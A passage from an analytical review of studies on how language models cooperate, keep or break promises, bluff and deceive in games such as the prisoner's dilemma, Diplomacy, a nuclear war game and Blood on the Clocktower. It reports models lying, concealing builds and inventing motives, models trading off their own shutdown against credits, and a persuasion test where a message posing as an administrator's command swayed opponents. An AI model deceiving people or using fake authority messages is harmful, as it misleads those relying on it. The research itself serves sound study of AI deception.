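instead of 37% in those rounds. Opus had 68%. So nearly half of the gap between them goes with the partners' behaviour and the rest with Haiku's weaker response to cooperation. The split is only approximate, because scripts such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a model that cooperates with them. No change of partners would rescue GPT-5 Nano, though, which cooperated in only 2% of rounds even after its partner had cooperated.

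Each combination has only one game, but this is less of a problem because each flagship's rate pools between 56 and 90 games. The 95% interval is 64% to 79% for Opus 4.6 and 47% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. This is enough data to distinguish Opus from most of its rivals, but not to rank the four large Claude models, whose rates are within 2.5 points of each other.

The trial counts need correcting. Affonso gives 54,560 games for the smaller models and about 3,300 for the flagships, but a total of only 51,906. The counts in the study's list of models add up to that total, with 47,969 games for the smaller models and 3,937 for the flagships, so 54,560 was probably the number planned. The correction would not change the ranking much, but it means the grid of games was less complete than the description suggests.

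Affonso also compares the models with a human average of 37% from one-shot games. People cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a human cooperation rate of 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% when partners changed. Compared with the 56.1% rate, Gemini 3 Pro looks ordinary and Claude Opus 4.6 only moderately generous. This comparison is also rough, because Affonso's flagship models played against scripted opponents and in several games.

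### Opposite drifts at OpenAI and Google

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models and rose with each generation of Google's Flash models. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of its decisions, GPT-4.1 Mini in 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3%. The still smaller Nano models fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). All of these models played under the same design, so the difference between scripted and live opponents cannot explain the trends.

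The larger models do not follow them. OpenAI's fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence supports large shifts between versions, but not a steady direction for either company.

Affonso mistakenly warns that a business moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see its agent defect 33 times as often. The 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. According to the published figures, GPT-5 Mini defects in 94% of decisions and GPT-4o Mini in 50%, so the agent would defect less than twice as often. A buyer would still notice the change, because the agent would cooperate only about an eighth as often.

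### Value or oversight?

The study's main argument is based on the tenth round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in that round in 41 of 72 games (56.9%), and Gemini 3 Pro in none of 61. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, since the 95% Wilson intervals are 45–68% and 0–6%. Affonso infers that the most cooperative Claude models may favour cooperation for its own sake, as a "terminal value", while the Gemini 3 models build trust in order to exploit it at the end.

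Opus's 57% cooperation rate in the last round understates how cooperative it was, because the figure pools every scripted partner, including the one that always defects. Opus had cooperated in 55.6% of ninth rounds, so it apparently played the last round like any other. Against tit-for-tat in the standard game, cooperating to the end earns only 2 points fewer than defecting in the last round alone, as Gemini 3 Pro tends to do. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection matches the strategy derived by backward induction, but it earns less than half as much as either of those strategies.

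Opus may not have treated the tenth round as special. Affonso concedes that the design cannot rule out that these models lack the inclination to apply backward induction to cooperation. That would be strange for a flagship model, because defecting in the last round requires only the first step of the induction, noticing that there will be no round 11, and the prompt includes the current round number and the total. GPT-4.1, an older model, took that step almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it often enough to halve its cooperation rate between the ninth round and the tenth.

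Small models may well fail to adjust their behaviour when a game is about to end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters kept contributing its usual amount in the final round at all but one temperature setting, even though the prompt had announced that the round was the last. People usually contribute somewhat less at the end.

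A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion for Claude. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each play 180 games of 20 rounds against scripted partners. Half of the partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and treating defection leniently. The other half were extortionate, cooperating just often enough to make it worthwhile for the model to continue. The prompt gave the partner's reputation, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face, which could show joy, regret or anger.

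The three models cooperated at similar rates overall (56.7%, 52.3% and 54.4%), but they differed in the last round against generous partners. Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation. When the partner had a bad reputation, it cooperated more if the partner's expressions had been friendly.

To check that the models understood the payoffs, de Melo and colleagues also gave them a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. All three models cooperated every time. Claude also cooperated far less with extortionate partners than with generous ones, so its cooperation depended on how its partner played. These results make it unlikely that Claude misunderstood the game. They don't show whether Claude favours cooperation in the last round or just continues a successful habit, because defecting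 there would have gained only 2 points in a game worth about 100.

Increasing the reward for defection would help to show why Opus cooperates in the tenth round. Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma already vary the reward for a lone defector from 4 to 7 points, against 3 for mutual cooperation. If Opus cooperates in the tenth round at 4 but not at 7, it is weighing the points it would give up. If its cooperation rate does not change, the model either cares a good deal about cooperating or is not calculating the payoffs at all. The centipede game, which is also among the 38, could distinguish between those two explanations. Players take turns either to grab a growing pot or to pass, and the strategy given by backward induction is to grab it at once. A model that grabbed the pot at once and still cooperated in the tenth round of the prisoner's dilemma would clearly be able to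 reason backwards.

Gemini's results are harder to reconcile. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in Affonso's tenth round, but in the later experiment Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round when its partner was described as generous and well regarded. Affonso's label "strategic exploiter" is therefore too strong for the model family, since it implies that Gemini would never cooperate in the last round.

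### Cooperation that nobody will hear about

Strategic cooperation should also weaken when nobody will find out. Perrault and Wilder (2026) apply this idea to newer models in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. In their simulated economy, a model earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for its computing. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently. The model chooses between packages of tasks that pay different amounts to itself and to another model. In the basic version, the other model never learns about the choice. In a second version, future partners can see the model's record, which gives it a selfish reason to be generous.

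GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more away when their choices were public, so at least part of their cooperation was strategic. Claude Fable 5.1 gave away about as much in private as in public. Even in private, it valued most other models' credits as highly as its own and accepted shutdown to keep them running. The main exception was a partner that, according to the prompt, spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that partner be shut down. Perrault and Wilder conclude that most of Fable's cooperation was not a means to some further benefit.

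That is better evidence than a last round, because the stakes within the game were much higher than 2 points. But the setting was plainly fictional, and small changes of wording had large effects. Sol often accepted its own shutdown when its "continuation" would get 10,000 credits in return, but almost never when its "fork" would, though the prompt described the two in otherwise identical terms. When the prompt said that this was a repeated evaluation scored on average credits, Sol and GLM became much less cooperative, and Fable began to favour its own copies. Perrault and Wilder say that current models' dispositions in this area are not very "sticky".

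### Earlier tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested an older generation of models in 2025. The players were ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model, with two copies of each, and they played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each of five phases, high-scoring players gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The models' prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round and an instruction to maximise their total score. The researchers ran seven such tournaments once each, with some changes to the set of players.

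| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

A selfish player can benefit from cooperating at the first two settings, where the chance of another round is above one half. Cooperation and self-interest clearly conflict only in the 75% tournament. There, Gemini took over most of the population and GPT-4o mini died out, which the paper calls catastrophic. Yet their average scores were nearly equal, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. The extinction was due in large part to the rule for making copies, which squares each player's relative score and so magnifies small differences.

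GPT-4o mini's cooperation in that tournament looks more like poor reasoning than like a value. In one explanation it noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated because this "could foster trust" and lead to more cooperative rounds. This argument appeals to self-interest but gets the numbers wrong. Gemini made a similar mistake once, when it took the expected length of the match to be 4 rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated. A model that valued cooperation for its own sake would not need to get the arithmetic wrong to cooperate, though these explanations may not show what produced the moves.

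The harmony game gives another reason to be careful with older models. De Melo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, although cooperating always earned them more points. If models often miss points they could get simply by cooperating, their choices in the prisoner's dilemma are weak evidence of their preferences.

Claude 3 Haiku joined GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the last of the seven tournaments, where most of the players were language models. After cooperating and being exploited, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Payne and Alloui-Cros present these rates as part of each model's strategic fingerprint. But GPT-4o mini's rate roughly tripled when the opponents changed, from 15.5% in the ordinary tournament with the same chance of a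 match ending after each round.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tests for grudges, which Affonso's rates cannot measure. One of the scripted players defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated with this player in the first round and never again. It did the same when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, added cover stories and lengthened the game, though it was somewhat more cooperative in two variants with payoffs in coins. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

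Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, and they suggest that it may be unable to use backward induction. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, however, it took advantage by defecting in all ten rounds, which earns the most points. They set the temperature to 0, so GPT-4 always gave its most likely answer. This makes each result easy to reproduce, but the finding that GPT-4 "never" forgives describes only its most likely move, not how often it would forgive at ordinary settings.

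### Which comparisons hold

Two models appear in both of the large studies, under nearly the same names. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in about 87% of its decisions in Payne and Alloui-Cros's two ordinary tournaments and 50% in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% and 77% of its decisions in the two tournaments and 28.5% in Affonso's games. The difference in levels between the studies is unsurprising, since one has a random ending and an instruction to maximise points, while the other has a known ending and a wider set of games. GPT-4o Mini was the more cooperative and forgiving of the two models in both studies.

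The two forgiveness rates are also not directly comparable. Payne and Alloui-Cros measure forgiveness only after rounds in which the model itself had cooperated. Affonso also counts rounds after mutual defection, when offering to cooperate means breaking a deadlock. A model can readily forgive a first betrayal and still rarely offer to cooperate after both players have defected.

A difference in cooperativeness between two models also may not hold for other models from the same companies. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros had reason to describe OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless. A year later, in Affonso's study, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 57% of its decisions and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 6%.

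Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality in the prompt, but did not run these conditions at scale. Other experiments suggest that they would have mattered a lot. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) assigned models an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Two neutral GPT-5.4 Mini players cooperated 88% of the time, and two aggressive ones less than 1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 41% for two aggressive players and almost 100% for two neutral ones. In Affonso's experiment, the same Gemini model cooperated 36% of the time with no attitude in the prompt.

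The language of the prompt can also change how the models rank. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), pairs of GPT-4o or Mistral players with cooperative personalities mostly defected when the game was in Vietnamese. Models that did relatively well together in English often did worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa. Affonso's ranking comes from English prompts.

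## Honesty, bluffing and broken promises

Researchers can measure a model's honesty in games where players talk before they move, by comparing what the model says with what it knew and what it did next. In a game without communication, a model can defect without saying anything false. Diplomacy suits this kind of measurement because an attack usually needs help. Each unit has a strength of 1, every unit that supports it adds 1, and the stronger side wins. Suppose a German army holds Belgium and England wants to take it. England's fleet can't do so alone, so France writes that its army in Picardy will support the attack. When all the orders are revealed at once, France's army has held its position instead of supporting the fleet.

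The board doesn't show why France failed to help England as promised. France may have planned from the start to break its promise, or it may have changed its mind when Germany made a better offer. It may also have tried to help but written an order that the game could not accept.

A lie is a statement that the speaker thinks is false but wants someone to believe. A promise that the speaker never intends to keep is therefore a lie about the speaker's plans. Someone who makes a sincere promise and later changes their mind has not lied, though they may have to lie to hide the change. A bluff that the rules permit is the kind of false claim or show of strength that every player has agreed to expect, such as a big bet on a poor hand in poker. Diplomacy has no rule against lying to an ally, so the deception in even the worst betrayal is within the rules.

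Evidence of what a language model "takes to be false" has to come from something like its private notes, and sometimes the model may have no settled view about what it is saying. *Deception Scales*, a website about models in another game of betrayal, borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who produces something plausible without tracking the truth.

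### Cicero

The argument over intentions began before chatbots played Diplomacy. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a small language model with a planning program and played against people in ordinary English. *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* (Cross, 2026) reports that Cicero's designers wanted it to be largely honest and never to backstab an ally intentionally, yet it made promises it never intended to keep.

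Cicero wrote its messages to fit its current plan but kept revising the plan afterward, so a promise could be accurate when sent and broken by the time the orders went in. To show that Cicero broke a promise by design, a critic needs evidence that the betrayal was already in the plan when the message was sent.

USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes an attempt to measure how much Cicero deceived people. The researchers collected more than 27,000 messages from 24 games (about 200 hours of play) and built a system to analyse their meaning. Duffy and colleagues cite Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) for the conclusion that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, not better communication.

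### France and its six weak neighbours

Cicero needed special training on human games, but Duffy and colleagues' harness, which they described in a March 2026 paper, lets an ordinary language model play without any. The model under test always plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. There are three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders, and play stops in 1925. The score adds up how long the model survived, how many supply centres it held and, if it won, how many years were left, but doesn't count whether it kept its promises.

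Larger models tended to score higher, and the scores correlated fairly well (r = 0.65) with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The benchmark therefore measures something close to general ability. To measure diplomacy specifically, the researchers used the ratings, from enemy to ally, that each player gives the others after every negotiation round. They compared the average rating France received from its six neighbours with the average for other models with an army of the same size, because players come to dislike a neighbour as it grows.

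OpenAI's o3 kept good relations even though it usually built a large army, while Kimi-K2 scored about as well but did not keep good relations. Duffy and colleagues treat this as a sign of diplomatic skill, which seems fair, but it doesn't show that o3 was honest. Every had described o3 as a schemer, and a successful schemer's victims would still rate it as a friend.

Lying also worked on weak opponents, to some extent. In another experiment, every other power began by regarding Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. They tried six methods, with 20 trials of each, and used three different models as Turkey. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies improved a power's attitude 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved almost nothing. The most effective method was a message posing as an administrator's command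 to obey, which worked 31% of the time. The experiment didn't measure how willing the persuaders were to lie, because the researchers told them to, but it does mean that a model trying to win against such opponents has a reason to lie.

### Counting broken promises

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence (a pact not to attack), neutrality (staying out of the way), offence (a joint attack) and support for another power's units. If a message seemed to contain several promises, the software kept only the one that the first copy was most confident about. A second copy then checked the next set of orders. The betrayal rate is the share of these promises that France broke, including by failing to act.

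| Promises broken | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

(The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from their rates for each type and the mix of promises they made.)

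All four models broke most of their promises to attack or give support, and kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models are beginning to understand how much strategic sacrifice a promise requires, and are keeping the promises that require little. But a clumsy player who meant to keep every promise would produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while to keep a promise of support, it has to remember the promise, name the right units and provinces, and write the order correctly.

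Some of the broken promises must also come from rejected orders (6% to 14% of the total, as mentioned earlier), which the software turns into holds. It is possible to estimate how much they inflate the betrayal rates. Let d be the share of promises that a model would break even if all its orders were legal, and e the share of orders that fail. If each promise depends on one order, the tracker will record

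d + (1 − d)e

Kimi-K2 is recorded as breaking 61.6% of its promises of joint attacks. Correcting for invalid orders at the highest error rate, 14%, lowers this to about 55%. Making the same correction for its promises of support lowers its overall rate from 51% to about 48%. If every such promise needed two legal orders, the overall rate would be about 44%. So invalid orders inflate the figures but explain only a small part of them.

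The 14% is an average over all orders, and support orders, which Duffy and colleagues mention as an early trouble spot, are harder to write than most. A legal order can still fail if it supports a move that the ally never makes. Rejected orders can also make a model look more honest. If it promises peace and then writes an invalid order for a surprise attack, its army stays put and the tracker may well count the promise as kept.

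The comparison between Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is more informative than the overall rate of broken promises. The two models broke promises of joint attacks at almost the same rate (61.6% and 59.8%), but Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of its defence pacts, compared with 18.9% for Gemini, and broke promises of neutrality at three times Gemini's rate. Attacking someone usually requires a valid order, so incompetence is a poor explanation for this gap. Part of the overall difference comes from the mix of promises, since joint attacks made up 48% of Kimi-K2's promises and 25% of Gemini's. With Gemini's mix, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises, so most of the overall gap would remain.

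These rates are only as good as the judges. Duffy and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o, set to different temperatures, label 50 messages. They agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Substituting 0.5 and 0.84 gives 0.5(1 − p_e) = 0.84 − p_e, so p_e = 0.68. Two judges who read none of the messages would agree that often if each chose labels at random, giving the same label 80% of the time and the other 20% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The observed 84% is therefore halfway between chance and perfect agreement, a level usually called moderate.

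Even perfect agreement would show only that GPT-4o is consistent with itself. If it classifies a vague "I look forward to working with you" as a promise, all three copies will probably do so, and models that write a lot of pleasantries will look treacherous. It would help to compare the judgments with those of human readers, and to add a third judge that reads each player's private diary, which the harness already provides, to see whether the model planned the betrayal, changed its mind or thought it was keeping its word. "Betrayal rate" is a strong name for a measure that currently combines these three cases.

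### Claude in 2025 and 2026

The promise tracker did not cover any Claude model. Claude's reputation as the honest player of Diplomacy comes from the 2025 matches. Lacort and Alfaro wrote in Xataka On that Claude Opus 4 was a self-destructive pacifist in those matches and refused to betray others even when this guaranteed its defeat, while o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns. One result in Duffy and colleagues' data weakly supports this reputation. Every model except Claude Opus 4 had steeply worse relations with the other powers as it gained supply centres.

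A September 2026 chart by a user called sensho shows the opposite pattern from the 2025 accounts. In the chart, the Claude models lie most, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wins without lying. A chart alone is weak evidence, because a ranking of liars depends heavily on what counts as a lie, how many games it covers and who the opponents were. But the chart and the 2025 accounts could both be right.

The models are different. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the report of its pacifism is not evidence about successors that the company trained more than a year later. The section on cooperation described changes at least as large between versions of OpenAI's small models. The harness can matter just as much. A prompt that calls for world domination, like the standard one in *AI Diplomacy*, puts more pressure on a player to be dishonest than one that only gives the rules. More rounds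 of negotiation also mean more promises that can be broken.

GPT-6 Astra's clean record, if it holds up, might be due to its strength as a player, since a model that can win by manoeuvre has little need to lie, while a losing one may have no other option. Distinguishing honesty from strength would require comparing models in positions where a lie would help each of them equally.

How deception is counted also affects the results. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had copies of GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulation, with some groups sharing a goal and others competing. Surprisingly, 28.65% of messages were deceptive among agents with a shared goal, compared with 21.65% among competitors. Counting deceptions per opportunity instead of per message widened the gap from 0.65 to 2.22 standard deviations, because the competitors had mostly stopped talking and hoarded what they had.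 A model that says little will tell few lies, so if Claude negotiates at length and another model hardly at all, a chart of lies per game will make Claude look worse than a chart of lies per message would.

### Promises that the researchers made

Small games avoid some of these problems because they have no map to misread. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in April 2026 on six games, including group dilemmas like those in Affonso's study, such as fishing in a shared lake. The players announce what they will do, then act in private. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk because they aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs.

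On average, the models did something other than what they had supposedly announced in 56.6% of cases, but they had not made the announcements themselves. The researchers assigned the announcements, covering all the distinct possibilities, so that every model faced the same choices. They told the model "You publicly announced" the assigned action, and also told it to maximise its payout.

The 56.6% can be compared with the "lying rate" of a model that pays no attention to its own announcements. Three of the games have two options and three have six. Such a model's choice would differ from its announcement half the time in a game with two options and five times out of six in a game with six, which averages to 66.7% over the six games. GPT-5 Mini scored exactly 66.7% with groups of three, four and five players, so it looks like a model that ignored the announcements. Only Gemini 3 Flash scored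 higher.

| Model | Announcements broken | Reasoning never mentions the announcement | Reasoning shows explicit or strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.7% | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% | 40% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 55.5% | 81% | 2% |
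| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% | 5% |

The last two columns give shares of the broken announcements. For these columns, GPT-5.1 read the explanations for 20,428 moves that broke an announcement and rated the playing model's awareness of the break from 1 to 5. In about half of the explanations, the model never mentioned its announcement. In another 30%, it acknowledged the change in neutral words, such as "reconsidering". It used words like "betray" or reasoned about the strategy of announcing one thing and doing another in only 16%.

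Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models broke promises without voicing any awareness of it. But their counts support this for only four of the nine models: GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2. For the other five, most explanations at least acknowledged the change. The prompt also asked for only brief reasoning, so an explanation that doesn't mention the change is weak evidence that the model hadn't considered it.

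Some of the explanations that do show awareness are odd. The researchers picked an announcement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 saying that it would catch no fish. The model then caught five and explained that it had announced zero to encourage the others to catch more. The judge gave this explanation the top score for strategic awareness, but it is better evidence that a model will invent a motive for something it is told it did.

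Breaking an announcement can also be the right thing to do. Suppose three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has announced a catch of two fish, and the others four each. If they all keep their word, they will catch ten and everyone will get nothing. The first player can prevent this by catching one fish instead of two. Shi and colleagues call this a win-win lie, as distinct from a selfish lie, which helps the liar at the group's expense. The models told a win-win lie 72.9% of the time when one was available, compared with 38.4% for selfish lies. The distinction is useful, though "lie" is a poor word for a change of plan that benefits everyone.

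The public goods game is the cleanest of the six tests. Players decide how many of their five tokens to put into a pot, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. With three players, each token put in returns only half a token to its owner, so a selfish player always does best by contributing nothing. A model that ignored its announcement would break it 83% of the time, as GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke between 42% and 49% of its announcements, depending on group size, so it often gave up tokens to do what it had supposedly said it would do.

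Qwen3-30B never broke its announcement in this game, but that is weak evidence that it was the most honest of the nine. In the weakest-link game, where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group and any effort above that is wasted, it stuck to its announced number well over 90% of the time when changing it would have gained points and harmed nobody. It was apparently just repeating the number in the prompt. It changed its number more often in the lake game, but in one case it caught five fish after "announcing" none, even though its explanation said that catching none was best.

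An announcement written by the researchers is hardly a promise in the ordinary sense, and Shi and colleagues leave letting the models write their own to future work. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, uses repeated games and records a model's private plan before its announcement, which makes it possible to tell a promise the model planned to break from a later change of mind.

### Threats and silence in a nuclear race

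*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) looked for unprompted deception. It was published in June 2026 and covers 54 matches between 15 models in a two-player war game on a small grid. A player wins by destroying the enemy base, usually with a nuclear bomb, which requires a silo and 25 units of uranium. Neither player can see the other's uranium. Players may send a message every turn, and the prompt gives the rules without suggesting bluffing.

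In the last four turns of a match, 28% of the losers' messages contained a threat or a boast, compared with 27% of the winners'. Ricci calls the losers' messages genuine emergent deception, in which losing models project strength they do not have. But if the losers were trying to hide weakness, one would expect a larger gap. A nuclear launch is also secret until the bomb lands, so many losers could not have known they were about to lose, and their threats may have been sincere.

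The counting method is also crude. Software searched the messages for words such as "surrender", "launch" and "strike", so an accurate warning counts the same as an empty one. When losing, MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each used such words in about half their messages, while Gemini Flash 3.5 almost never did. With 15 matches or fewer for each model, this difference could reflect tone as easily as honesty.

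On turn 16 of one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 uranium and a working silo, and offered a draw. GLM 5.2, which had only 11 uranium, found the threat credible and accepted. Ricci presents this, the only peace in the 54 matches, as successful deterrence. But the board shows that DeepSeek had 24 uranium, so its claim was false, whether it was a bluff or a miscount. It isn't clear that the claim helped DeepSeek, which needed only one more unit to be able to launch and win.

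Ricci also compared what the players did with what they said in the same turn. They mentioned anything nuclear in only 14% of the turns in which they built a silo, and in 36% they wrote something placid instead, such as a remark about peaceful development. They announced 22% of attacks, 41% of new tanks and 48% of launches. Tanks are a fairer comparison with silos than launches are, because by the time of a launch there is little else to talk about. The players were about three times as likely to mention a new tank as a new silo.

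That is consistent with deliberate concealment, but Ricci points out that a model handling three actions may have just left the silo out. Even deliberate silence would not be a lie, because a player in a war game has no duty to tell its enemy what it is building, and "securing our resource foundation" may have been true. Calling this deceptive holds the model to a standard of openness that no human player would meet.

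### When the role requires lying

Honesty is hardest to infer from play in Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game like Werewolf but with more elaborate powers. The evil players know one another and protect a Demon, who kills somebody each night. The good players do not know who is who, and vote each day on whom to execute. Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 having models play the game for *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. In each of the 386 games behind his ranking, copies of one model played all the good characters and copies of another played all the evil ones.

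GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. A lead of D points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which for 430 points is 92%. Seven months separated the release of the two models, so skill at this game is rising quickly.

The evil teams' schemes were sophisticated. In one game, the Demon of an Astra team claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power would outlast his death privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The village executed the teammate, and a good player later confirmed that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and survived to win.

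In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil side against Opus 4.6. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but an evil player knew that she would become the Demon if he died, so she joined in accusing him. She then proposed that if his death did not end the game, the village should execute the player who claimed to be the Saint, and the Saint agreed. Evil wins immediately if the village executes the Saint. A judge that checks messages for false statements would have passed her accusation because it was true, although it was part of the trap.

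These games may reveal little about a model's willingness to lie, because an evil player, like any traitor in a hidden-role game, has almost no choice about whether to deceive. If a model that is scrupulously honest elsewhere would lie in this game as readily as one that isn't, its lies are no evidence of which kind of model it is. The ranking doesn't isolate skill at lying either, because it combines a model's results as liar and as detective. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, reports the two sides separately. Its top two models have almost equal ratings, but Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%. With 34 and 26 matches, the gap between their evil records could be due to chance.

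If sensho's chart is right, GPT-6 Astra is both the strongest player of Clocktower, where the evil roles require lying, and an honest winner in Diplomacy, where lying is optional.

### Whether permitted deception should count

One view is that bluffing in a game should not count against a model at all. Everyone at a poker table has agreed to the bluffing, and no one leaves with a false belief about anything outside the game. A player who refuses to bluff lets the others down. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* implicitly takes this view, presenting Werewolf as a test of "soft skills" such as communication and negotiation that future assistants will need. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* adds that Werewolf lets researchers test, without real-world consequences, whether models can detect manipulation.

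The opposite view starts from the fact that a model has no separate faculty for games. The ability to keep a false story consistent through several days of questioning, and to coordinate it privately with accomplices, would be just as useful for deceiving users, so safety researchers want to see it early. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Among Us* that it is surprisingly hard to get models to deceive in a natural way. They say that most tests force a situation or persona on the model, whereas a social deduction game leaves it free to choose among many kinds of deception. This is a good argument for using such games to study how models deceive, but a weaker one for using them to study whether models want to deceive, because the researchers also force the impostor role on the model.

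Developers have not always accepted deception just because a game's rules allow it. Meta wanted Cicero to avoid intentional backstabbing in Diplomacy, a game famous for it. Cicero played against people, some of whom would presumably have minded being betrayed. By contrast, when Every launched its matches, it called seeing whether a model could lie and betray "the cherry on top".

The first view seems right about what a single lie proves, and the second about why the skill deserves attention. A lie in a game that permits lying should count as evidence of a model's ability to deceive, but as hardly any evidence of its willingness. Refusing to lie is more informative, because it can mean giving up an advantage. Claude Opus 4, which stayed loyal and lost in 2025, therefore gave better evidence of a disposition than any of Astra's victories in Clocktower, provided that Opus 4 could see the betrayals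 it was declining. A lie that gains the liar nothing is also informative, since the aim of winning doesn't explain it either. The permission to lie covers only the players, so a model that misled the people running the game about what it had done would be lying in the ordinary sense.

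## Ambition and the pursuit of dominance

At least four different tendencies can lead a model to the same victory in a war game, and a model can have any one of them without the others. People who watch these games tend to call the winners ambitious, power-hungry or ruthless, as if the words meant the same thing.

The most ordinary sense of ambition is effort, meaning how hard a player works at a goal somebody else set. For example, a Civilization player told to win might spend 300 turns building universities so that it can launch the first spaceship. It is working very hard, but it has no goal beyond its orders and may never attack another player.

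Ambition, in the strict sense, is adopting larger goals than anyone assigned. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier and it starts planning a chain of twenty shops, the agent is ambitious. It may even neglect the search for a supplier, but it has not attacked or tried to control anyone.

A player seeks dominance when it tries to gain more control over others than its own success or safety requires, with or without violence. In Welfare Diplomacy, for example, where each player's result is just its own point total, a player could make its neighbours so dependent on its protection that none dares to move without its permission. If their obedience adds nothing to the player's points or security, the best explanation is that the player wants control for its own sake.

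Aggression is attacking or threatening others for any reason. A cornered player that attacks a much stronger neighbour is aggressive but has no prospect of ruling anybody. In the battle royale, GPT 5.4 killed more opponents than any other model, but every kill earned it points.

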